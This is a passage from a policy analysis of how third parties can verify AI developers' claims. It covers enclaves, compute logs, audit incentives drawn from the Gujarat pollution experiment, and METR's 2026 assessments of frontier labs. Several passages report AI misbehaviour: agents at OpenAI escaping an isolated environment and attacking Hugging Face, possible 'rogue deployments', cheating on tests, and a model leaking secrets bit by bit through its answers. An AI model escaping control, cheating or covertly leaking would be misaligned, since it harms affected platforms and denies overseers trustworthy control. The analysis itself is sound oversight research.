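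They tested the system on public data such as Wikipedia abstracts, with names and other details marked as secret, not on a developer's training logs. They also excluded attacks that read secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. Shumailov and colleagues had warned in 2025 that the H100's secure mode did not protect data in the chip's own memory the way ordinary processors do, so operators needed to isolate the chip physically. A developer that runs the enclave in its own building is well placed to attack the enclave.

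### Correct answers about incomplete logs

Suppose the developer trained its model with 4 units of compute in its own data centre and 3 in a rented one, but submits only the logs from its own. A zero-knowledge proof will correctly show that 4 is below the threshold of 6, and an enclave will correctly add up the logs and sign the answer, even though the real total is 7. The hash of the data proves that the developer didn't swap the logs after submitting them, but not that they were complete or true. Similarly, when a model is submitted for testing, attestation shows which model the tester ran, but not that the developer will release that model.

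It therefore helps to collect data from someone with less reason to lie than the developer. In the joint computation above, the cloud companies supplied the figures, so the developer could not understate them without a company's help. But the computation leaves out any cloud company that did not take part and any chips the developer owns. Someone outside the computation has to establish that the list of suppliers is complete.

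Attestation also requires someone to vouch for the chip. Duddu and He assume that every party trusts the manufacturers and any attestation signed with their keys. An auditor who conceals one finding can expect the developer to pay at most 50. With 100 developers, of which 30 have dangerous models, someone able to forge attestations could sell 30 false reports of "below", each worth 10 to its buyer, for a total of 300. Replacing many auditors with one manufacturer therefore leaves fewer people to monitor, but each could earn more by cheating.

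Rival governments are unlikely to trust the same chip manufacturer. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) argues that chips trusted by both sides are not yet feasible. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and even an electron microscope can barely detect the alteration. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

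Cankaya proposes instead that each side trust only its own chips. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables would record hashes of all the traffic and send only those to the verifier, while the developer kept the data itself. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and require the developer to supply the matching data to a sealed facility on its own site. Each side's computers there would rerun the work and check each other's results before anything left the facility. The two sides would share only simple parts, such as glass splitters that copy a light signal, which both could inspect under a microscope.

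Random checks can be effective on the traffic they cover. If 1% of the recorded work breaks the rules, 300 random checks will find at least one example with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. But if one check in a thousand produces a mismatch for technical reasons, an honest developer has a 26% chance of at least one mismatch in 300 checks. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, so that a cheating developer can't dismiss every mismatch as a technical fault and an honest developer isn't condemned for a fault that really was technical.

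The design requires guards, sensors and inspections to ensure that no work bypasses the recorded cables. Cankaya also thinks that total training compute is too coarse a measure to expose secret development, because it reveals little about what the chips were doing. The regulator may therefore get a correct answer to the compute query and still not learn what it wants to know.

### What is ready to use

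*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking the work that a developer declares from ruling out undeclared work. Cryptography and enclaves mainly help with declared work. To find undeclared work, a verifier has to account for the capacity of known data centres and look for secret ones.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of assurance: security features inside chips, devices on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect determined states to be able to evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. For example, nobody has yet developed a reliable way to use the traffic between chips to confirm that a cluster ran only the work its owner claimed. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with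 little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation, and on how loyal those people are or how well they lie.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume, pessimistically, that developers can spread training across many small data centres. One of their schemes would need special hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides had verified. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years. These are forecasts about systems that nobody has built at scale. Cankaya's paper is still a working draft, with an invitation to specialists to find its mistakes.

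A regulator dealing with companies in its own country has an easier task than rival states do. It may be willing to trust a commercial chip, and it can punish a company that hides a data centre. Enclaves are already practical for such a regulator when the models are small and the questions narrow, as long as someone checks what goes into the enclave.

### An AI model as the third party

Some questions are too vague to write as a formula. For these, Shumailov and colleagues propose that the parties agree on an AI model, its instructions and the few answers it may give, then run it in an environment where it cannot retain memory or send out anything else. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customer data safely. The model reads the company's code and may output only "YES" or "NO", so the regulator never sees the code.

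They concede that this replaces one trusted third party with another, but argue that the trust is of a different kind. A human intermediary has to choose to stay silent, whereas a model with no memory and two permitted answers has little opportunity to leak. Repetition weakens this protection. A dishonest model that answered once a week could leak one bit with each "YES" or "NO", or 52 bits in a year, enough to convey a secret number to 15 digits.

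The model's answers also have to be correct. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model now several generations old, to check whether 1,000 graph colourings were valid, meaning that no two connected points shared a colour. When it approved a colouring, it was right 83% of the time, but it approved only 14% of the valid ones. It was better at writing a program to do the check. Newer models would probably score higher, but where a program can answer the question, the parties can agree on the program instead of trusting the model's judgment.

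If running the model costs almost nothing, the intermediary can use it to audit every report. In the running example, it then needs to detect only one lie in five, which seems easy. But an honest developer faces more false alarms. If 5% of audits produce a false alarm, and the developer loses 50 each time, its expected loss is 2.5 per report, compared with 1 when the intermediary audited 40% of reports.

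The detection rate can also fall to zero if the developer has a copy of the model. Enclaves work best with open models, because everyone can verify exactly what is running, but a developer can privately test false logs on an open model and submit only a version that passes. A model that catches half of all false logs would then catch none of the ones it receives. A secret model is harder to prepare for, but the developer has to trust that its supplier didn't train it to leak information or to condemn particular companies. The parties could use several secret models from different suppliers and accept the majority's answer. A dishonest supplier would then need accomplices, and the parties would need some assurance that the suppliers were independent.

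## What controlled experiments show about auditors, silence and mediated reports

The theory of intermediaries predicts what people will do if they reason correctly about each other's incentives, and controlled experiments can test whether people reason that way. The experiment closest to AI auditing took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where private auditors were hiding factories' pollution from the regulator. Laboratory experiments address narrower questions, such as whether people become suspicious when someone withholds a fact. None of the experiments described here involved AI developers.

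### Auditors that factories chose and paid

From 1996, Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and the air, and send the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

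Under the rules, the regulator could ban an auditor that filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

To find out how false the reports were, the researchers hired engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. In plants under the existing system, the results for airborne particles were as follows:

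| Particle reading | Auditors' reports | Independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Auditors tended to report figures just under the limit, perhaps because a very clean report would have looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

### What the experiment changed

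The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the report said.
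- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors who are rewarded for each lie they prove may invent lies. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat avoided this problem because an auditor gained nothing by reporting more violations than the colleges would find.

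Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 81%, from about 29 readings in 100 to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the fall. Duflo and colleagues also found that these firms' readings fell short of the independent ones by less under the new rules, but this result was less certain statistically.

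These figures give a detection rate for the running example. Under the old rules, about 44% of readings were really over the limit, and auditors reported about 16%. If they never reported a clean reading as a violation, they revealed about 35% of violations. Under the new rules, the same calculation gives 86%. An intermediary that has to catch one lie in five would need to audit 57% of "below" reports with auditors working under the old rules, but only 23% with auditors working under the new ones. Changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors therefore improved detection as much as a large increase in the number of audits would have.

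### Whether honest audits reduced pollution

About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.211 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 0.5% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.143, and capping the top 1% lowers it to 0.114. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had histories of violations and other very high readings.

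The reduction was mostly in water pollution. The effect on air pollution and the rise of 2.7 percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limit were both small enough that they could have been due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which cut their pollution but often remained above the limit.

The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern. When it found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that expected a severe penalty. An honest AI auditor could similarly have little effect on developers if the recipient of its reports rarely acted on them.

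The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant, but they call the numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could weaken over time, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

### Which change did the work

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeated measurements and accuracy bonuses, because every plant under the new rules received all four. Duflo and colleagues explain that the parts support each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some checks. And if nobody checked the readings, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant.

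The bonus began a year later than the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.257 standard deviations relative to its previous trend, with no similar jump under the old rules. But the researchers did not randomize which plants had the bonus in which year, so something else that happened at the same time could have contributed. Copying only the central fund into AI auditing therefore might not reproduce the Gujarat result.

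Participation was a weakness under both sets of rules. Roughly 30% of plants failed to submit an audit in a typical year, even though the regulator could legally close them for it. Some had good reasons, such as a change of product that made them ineligible. But the results suggest that under the old rules, especially dirty plants avoided filing, as the participation constraint would predict.

The repeated measurements depended on pollution being easy to measure twice. The colleges used the same methods as the auditors at the same outlets, so a large difference was good evidence of a false report. If a developer had trained a dangerous model to fail a hacking test, a second evaluator repeating the test would get the same low score, and an accuracy bonus would reward the first evaluator for a false result. The second evaluator would have to use different methods, and someone would then have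 to decide whether a difference in results showed dishonesty or a better test.

Random assignment also works best with many auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year and 34 in the second. If only two or three organisations can evaluate an advanced AI model, a developer can guess fairly well who will evaluate it next, and an evaluator can expect to work with the same developer again. Central payment would still remove the developer's direct control over the fee, but the two sides would have more chances to exchange favours.

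### Whether people treat silence as bad news

Unravelling, in which everyone except the worst type ends up disclosing, requires recipients to be suspicious of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about how their decisions turned out.

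The senders behaved reasonably given what the receivers did. Their stated beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, and those who expected more generous responses withheld more. The theory therefore predicted senders' responses to receivers fairly well, but was less good at predicting what receivers would infer.

Suppose the sender has a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and gains more the higher the receiver guesses. If receivers guess 3 whenever they hear nothing, senders with 1 or 2 do better by staying silent. The average number behind a silence is then 1.5, half of what the receivers guess. Receivers who learn the true numbers can lower their guesses, but those who don't may keep guessing too high.

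This mistake would be harmful in the earlier example, where some harmless developers have lost their computing records. Of every 100 developers, 44 are silent, and 30 of those have dangerous models. A recipient that delays any model with a probability of danger above 0.5 should delay all 44 models. But a recipient that draws no conclusion from silence will stick to its prior of 0.3 and delay none of them, even though the evidence other developers provide is sound.

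A government could avoid relying on the recipient's suspicion by classing any developer without complete records as "above" by default. The 14 harmless developers that had lost their records would still be wrongly classed as "above". Experience is less likely to solve the problem for AI regulators than for laboratory participants, because a regulator makes few such decisions and may never learn which silent developers had dangerous models.

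### Reports through a noisy mediator

Several theoretical schemes use noise to protect a person who reports honestly. Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Mediated Talk*, tested whether people can benefit from it. In their game, the state is s or t with equal probability, and only the sender knows which. The receiver then chooses L, C or R, and the payoffs depend on her choice and the state:

| Receiver's choice | Sender's payoff in state s | Receiver's payoff in state s | Sender's payoff in state t | Receiver's payoff in state t |
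|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 110 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 120 |
| R | 60 | 100 | 130 | 90 |

Without information, the receiver does best by choosing R. If the sender told her the state directly and honestly, she would choose L in state s and C in state t. But a sender in state t would then get 10 by telling the truth and 80 by claiming s, so he would lie. In equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing and chooses R, which gives each of them 95 on average.

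Now a mediator passes on every message of "t" but changes half the messages of "s" to "t". If senders are honest, a receiver who gets "t" knows that the state is t with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3

The receiver then expects 93 from choosing R, 80 from C and 40 from L, so she chooses R. After "s", she chooses L. A sender in state t now gets 130 by telling the truth and an average of 105 by lying. A sender in state s gets 85 by telling the truth and 60 by lying. Honesty is therefore the sender's best choice in either state. The average payoff rises from 95 to 107.5 for the sender and from 95 to 100 for the receiver. The noise helps both players because it makes the receiver too unsure to choose C.

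In the experiment, the most common behaviour moved towards these predictions, with senders coming to send the same message in both states under direct talk and different messages when using the mediator. By the end, it made no difference whether messages described the state or recommended an action. But the gain in payoffs was only moderate, and many participants did not behave as the theory predicted. A substantial share of senders told the truth in the first ten rounds of direct talk, even though they had reason to lie, and a substantial share still hid the state from the mediator in the last ten rounds, even though honesty was in their interest.

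Receivers also read too much into the messages they got. A receiver who fully believed a "t" from the mediator would choose C and expect 120, but would get 80 on average if senders were honest. Receivers in the experiment would have earned an average of 95 by ignoring every message and choosing R, but they earned less than that both with and without the mediator. With direct talk they earned less than 90, the lowest amount R could pay.

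The experiment supports the claim that noise added by a mediator can make people more willing to be honest. It does not test whether they would trust the mediator, which followed a fixed rule and had no interests of its own. An intermediary for AI developers would have to earn that trust and explain to the rule-maker what its reports and silences meant.

### Noise that the speaker adds

In the survey method known as randomized response, the person answering adds the noise, so nobody has to trust a mediator with the truth. Suppose that each developer privately draws one of two statements. With probability 3/4 the statement is "my model is dangerous", and with probability 1/4 it is "my model is harmless". The developer says only whether its statement is true. If 30 of 100 developers have dangerous models and all are honest, the expected number of "true" answers is

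0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40

The surveyor can calculate the figure of 30 from the 40 without knowing which developers make up the 30. A developer that answers "true" has a dangerous model with probability 22.5/40, or 56%.

Blume, Lai and Lim also tested this method as a laboratory game, in *Eliciting private information with noise*. The method increased truth-telling, even when an honest answer made the listener think worse of the speaker. But their theory shows that the game has many equilibria besides the honest ones, so the method does not guarantee honesty.

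More honesty doesn't always mean more information either. If the surveyor asked directly and half of the developers with dangerous models admitted to having them, the surveyor would identify 15 of those developers for certain. With randomized response, the surveyor would identify none for certain, even if everyone were honest.

*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments with less encouraging results. In several, randomized response produced lower estimates of sensitive behaviour than direct questions did, and in some it was also less accurate. Respondents with nothing to hide worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission.

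The same worry could defeat the survey of developers. If a developer with a harmless model draws the statement "my model is harmless", it should answer "true", but that answer makes its model look more dangerous. If all such developers answered "false" instead, the expected number of "true" answers would fall from 40 to 22.5, and the surveyor would calculate that minus 5% of developers had dangerous models.

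Randomized response is also poorly suited to a small industry. The random draws give the estimated share a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 honest respondents, but about 39 points with five, which is too large to be useful. The method might work better for surveying AI companies' employees, who are more numerous and may have more to fear individually from an honest answer.

### Linked decisions

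A quota is meant to keep people honest by making each claim use up part of a limited supply. Engelmann and Grimm (2012), in *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, tested this in a simple voting game where only the players knew how strongly they cared about the outcome. When randomly matched players could report freely, they overwhelmingly exaggerated, as theory predicts.

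Suppose two people want opposite outcomes on every question. Getting their way is worth 10 to someone who cares strongly and 2 to someone who cares weakly, with each equally likely. If both always claim to care strongly, a coin toss decides, and the winner's gain averages 6. If both are honest and the stronger preference wins, the gain averages 8, so the most any scheme could add is 2. A quota that lets each person claim a strong preference on half the questions would in theory achieve half of that improvement when there are two questions and about three-quarters when there are ten. It falls short because people sometimes care strongly about more or fewer than half the questions.

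In an early version of the study, *Overcoming Incentive Constraints?* (2006), Engelmann and Grimm report that Jackson and Sonnenschein's linking scheme captured nearly all the achievable efficiency gains. So the players responded to the quota much as predicted in theory, even though they received no payment for honesty.

This is good evidence that people can understand a quota and use their claims where they matter most. But the experimenters chose the questions and the probabilities of the preferences, so the experiment did not test what happens when the quota is wrong or players can use it up on worthless cases.

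### The ratchet effect with and without competition

The ratchet effect has also appeared in the laboratory. Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu (1999), in *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, had Chinese students and managers act as firms and central planners. Play moved only gradually towards the predicted outcome, in which productive firms hide their ability. Participants had to learn that a good result now would leave them worse off later.

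In the experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), workers held back output substantially when they and their employers could not find other partners. The effect nearly disappeared when either workers or employers had to compete. An employer is less able to exploit what a worker has revealed if the worker can leave for another employer.

An AI developer that could choose between intermediaries might be more willing to reveal a dangerous research method, because it could leave an intermediary that misused the information. But it could also choose the one that asked the fewest questions, as plants in the Gujarat experiment could choose lenient auditors. Competition between intermediaries would be safer if an independent body checked their accuracy and developers could not reward them for favourable reports.

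### Applying the results to a few large companies

Laboratory participants play for small sums and often need several rounds to learn which choices earn the most. In Blume and colleagues' direct-talk game and in the ratchet experiment, people were more open at first than the theory predicted and became more strategic with experience. AI companies may behave more like experienced participants, because their lawyers and policy staff can study a scheme before the first report is due. A pilot in which developers are open at first may therefore overstate how open they will be once they know how others use their answers.

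Regulators can also hire experts to interpret silence and noisy reports, and they can write down in advance what each report will mean. These steps should prevent some of the mistakes receivers made in the laboratory. But the experiments do not show how much these steps would help when the prior is uncertain, or when a company puts political pressure on the regulator to interpret the evidence favourably.

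It would be difficult to run the Gujarat experiment on frontier AI developers because there are so few of them. Suppose researchers randomly assigned three of six companies to a new audit system, and those three then produced the three most accurate reports. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so this would happen one time in 20 even if the new system had no effect. A smaller improvement, or one company behaving unusually, would leave the result unclear. Researchers could get more data by randomly varying how they audit individual models or reports, but each company would know about both systems and could change its behaviour under one because of the other.

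## What happened when four AI companies gave an evaluator private information

In February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI began giving METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, access to the most capable AI models they had in-house and private information about how they used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and in May it published one report on all four. The companies took part voluntarily, so METR could learn only what they were willing to share, on terms they accepted.

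### From private access to a public report

Outside evaluators had usually tested a single model shortly before its release, and OpenAI had supported such tests since GPT-4. But companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so these tests can come too late to reveal risks from that use. In November 2025, METR (2025) proposed assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals and combining the results into public reports on the industry.

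METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how the pilot worked:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models as of the assessment window, 16 February to 16 March. This included their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.
2. Each company supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving.
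3. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the industry report and published it on 19 May.

METR asked whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) could do serious harm inside these companies, whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

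### What the companies agreed to

A company could withdraw for any reason, without the public finding out, until it approved non-public information for publication. METR wrote the private reports before the companies approved anything, so a company could read METR's conclusions about it and then decide whether to stay. Companies therefore risked little by joining, which helped meet the participation constraint.

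Because companies could leave silently, outsiders also couldn't draw conclusions from a refusal. Readers of METR's report know which four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and left. Suppose all 100 companies in an industry joined, METR's findings would embarrass 30 of them, and 15 of those left. The public report would then cover 85 companies, of which 15, or 18%, had embarrassing findings. If companies had to leave publicly, readers could tell that the 15 missing companies probably had embarrassing findings too. With a silent exit, readers might take 18% as the figure for the whole industry.

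A company that stayed in the pilot could not veto the public report. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. A company with a veto can wait for the result and block a bad one, so readers learn little from a favourable report. In the pilot, each company had to decide whether to approve its information before METR wrote the public report, and approval committed it to publication.

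The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, including many of the facts behind METR's conclusions. Anonymity offers limited protection in a group of four. If METR attributed an incident to an unnamed participant, an outsider would have a one in four chance of guessing which one. Each of the other three companies could rule itself out, and would have a one in three chance.

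METR's report stated that, except where noted, METR knew of no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. METR decided for itself what counted as important. It acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it did not mention these removals individually. The statement was useful to readers who trusted METR's judgment, but it gave them no way to check that judgment.

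METR also sent the companies a draft of the public report one week before the planned publication date, presenting it as a notice rather than a request for approval. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to comments. This let the companies catch mistakes without giving them a right to block the report. They could still use the week to press for softer wording, so they and the public had to trust METR to judge which changes were justified.

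### Which facts METR could check

A company could give METR real access to a model and still mislead it about everything around the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence behind the assessment. Some came from METR's own tests and some from the companies:

| Question | Evidence METR produced itself | Evidence from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Results from four of its own benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | How staff used agents internally |
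| Might they try to do harm? | Cases of cheating in METR's tests | Incidents reported privately, and information about training |
| Would safeguards work? | Tests of models without written reasoning, and an exercise inside Anthropic | Descriptions of monitoring systems and model designs |

Some of this was new to the public. METR discussed incidents that companies had reported to it privately, and it used information about the models' designs to conclude that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It also published for the first time some findings from the three weeks one of its researchers had spent testing Anthropic's monitoring systems. An Anthropic employee had initiated that exercise separately from the pilot.

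Other conclusions relied on the companies' assurances. For example, the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training could have made the written reasoning a less reliable guide to how a model worked. METR could look for signs of it in the reasoning, but could not establish from the reasoning alone how a company had trained its model. To establish that, an evaluator would need the training code and records, and someone would have to confirm that the records were complete.

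METR also had to rely partly on the companies to identify their strongest models, because testing the model a company provides can't establish that the company has nothing better. METR's summary lists access to the best models among the things the companies provided, but doesn't describe a separate check.

METR had some information that could expose a large omission. Supplying a weak model would be inconsistent with reporting rapid progress or describing staff using AI for difficult work. Releasing a much stronger model soon after the assessment would also raise suspicion, although the company might have finished training it in the meantime. A company could more easily hide a small improvement, or a model that only a few employees used.

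### Why the evaluator needed the companies

METR wrote that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the terms of the pilot and smaller decisions during it. Partly for this reason, it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions despite these choices.

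Threatening to expel a company would have given METR little leverage, because a company could do METR more harm by excluding it. METR lists 22 risk assessments and marks 19 of them as partnerships with companies. The other three cover openly released models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without permission. It couldn't examine an unreleased model at Anthropic or OpenAI if the company refused.

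METR does not accept payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It therefore has less financial reason to please them than the Gujarat auditors had to please the factories that paid them. But METR may value continued access more than a fee, and a company deciding whether to invite it back may consider the same unfavourable findings that made the last report useful to the public.

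The companies took a risk too, because one evaluator now held secrets from four competitors. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels by sensitivity and limits who in the organisation can see it. METR (2026) also disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

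In the pilot, METR used the same basic terms for all four companies and had no comparison group, so nobody can tell which terms made the companies cooperate. All four might have joined without the silent exit, and they might have shared more if they had kept a veto. Unlike in Gujarat, nobody independently measured what the auditor had missed. METR could have ended up with the same evidence from an honest company as from one that concealed a serious problem well.

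The result may not apply to other companies either. The four participants agreed to join, and METR had worked with all of them before. A developer with worse safety practices, or less experience with outside evaluators, might have refused even these terms.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped an isolated environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and published its findings on 26 August.

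According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit carried out the investigation. They initially had two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

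Access to the right files helps an audit detect more only if somebody has time to read them. OpenAI had reason to cooperate, because outsiders already knew about the attack and wanted an explanation. But even if OpenAI had hidden nothing, the investigators could have missed important facts because their time was limited.

### Two versions of the same risk report

In its next long assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR received data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

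Private results raised one of the estimates. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 from Anthropic's benchmark index because it could include newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty (the 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8), but no outsider could have calculated the higher figure from public data.

METR also learned about models the public had never heard of. Its report lists three whose training ended between July and October, and another from 2022, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such a list makes it easier to notice whether a company has left out its strongest model, although Anthropic supplied both the list and its codenames.

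METR separately compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

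The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. Only someone who had read both versions could point this out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

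Anthropic gave METR figures that METR used to question Anthropic's public position. This is evidence that an evaluator dependent on a company can still disagree with it. METR's use of the figures could also produce a ratchet effect if Anthropic or another company responds by putting less in its next private report. The next report will be better evidence of whether that happens than anything published so far.

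Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of its research speed. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's statement about the redactions was therefore much less reassuring than the one in the pilot. This difference makes both statements more informative, because it shows that METR will report important redactions when it finds them.

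Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what had caused the acceleration would help other companies speed up. This is a strong reason to withhold methods from rivals, but outsiders need some of the same details to judge whether METR's estimate is right, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

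In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, explains why expert judgment cannot fully replace published evidence. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. An auditor can report that a factory exceeded a pollution limit without publishing every reading, because others agree on how to measure pollution. When researchers still disagree about the method, outsiders need to see more of the evidence.

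### What became of the September pledges

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later.

Negotiations over the details were more difficult. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

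On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

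These terms come fairly close to Anthropic's pledge, at least for METR. They give the evaluator much more opportunity than the pilot did to find facts the company hasn't offered. They also make it harder for Anthropic to remove inconvenient evidence by calling it confidential. METR hasn't yet published an assessment based on this access, so it is too early to know how the parties will handle a serious dispute over redactions.

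Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic plans three levels, with METR at the highest. At the lowest, evaluators conduct narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review.

This gradual approach makes sense if a company wants to learn whether it can trust an evaluator with secrets. But an evaluator hoping for promotion has a reason not to offend the company. An outside body could reduce this incentive by deciding promotions based on how accurate and secure the evaluator's earlier work was. Anthropic could then limit its losses from an untrustworthy evaluator without rewarding a lenient one.

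Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture could give the consulting firm two reasons to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspect have long had a similar conflict of interest. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

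### OpenAI's narrower version

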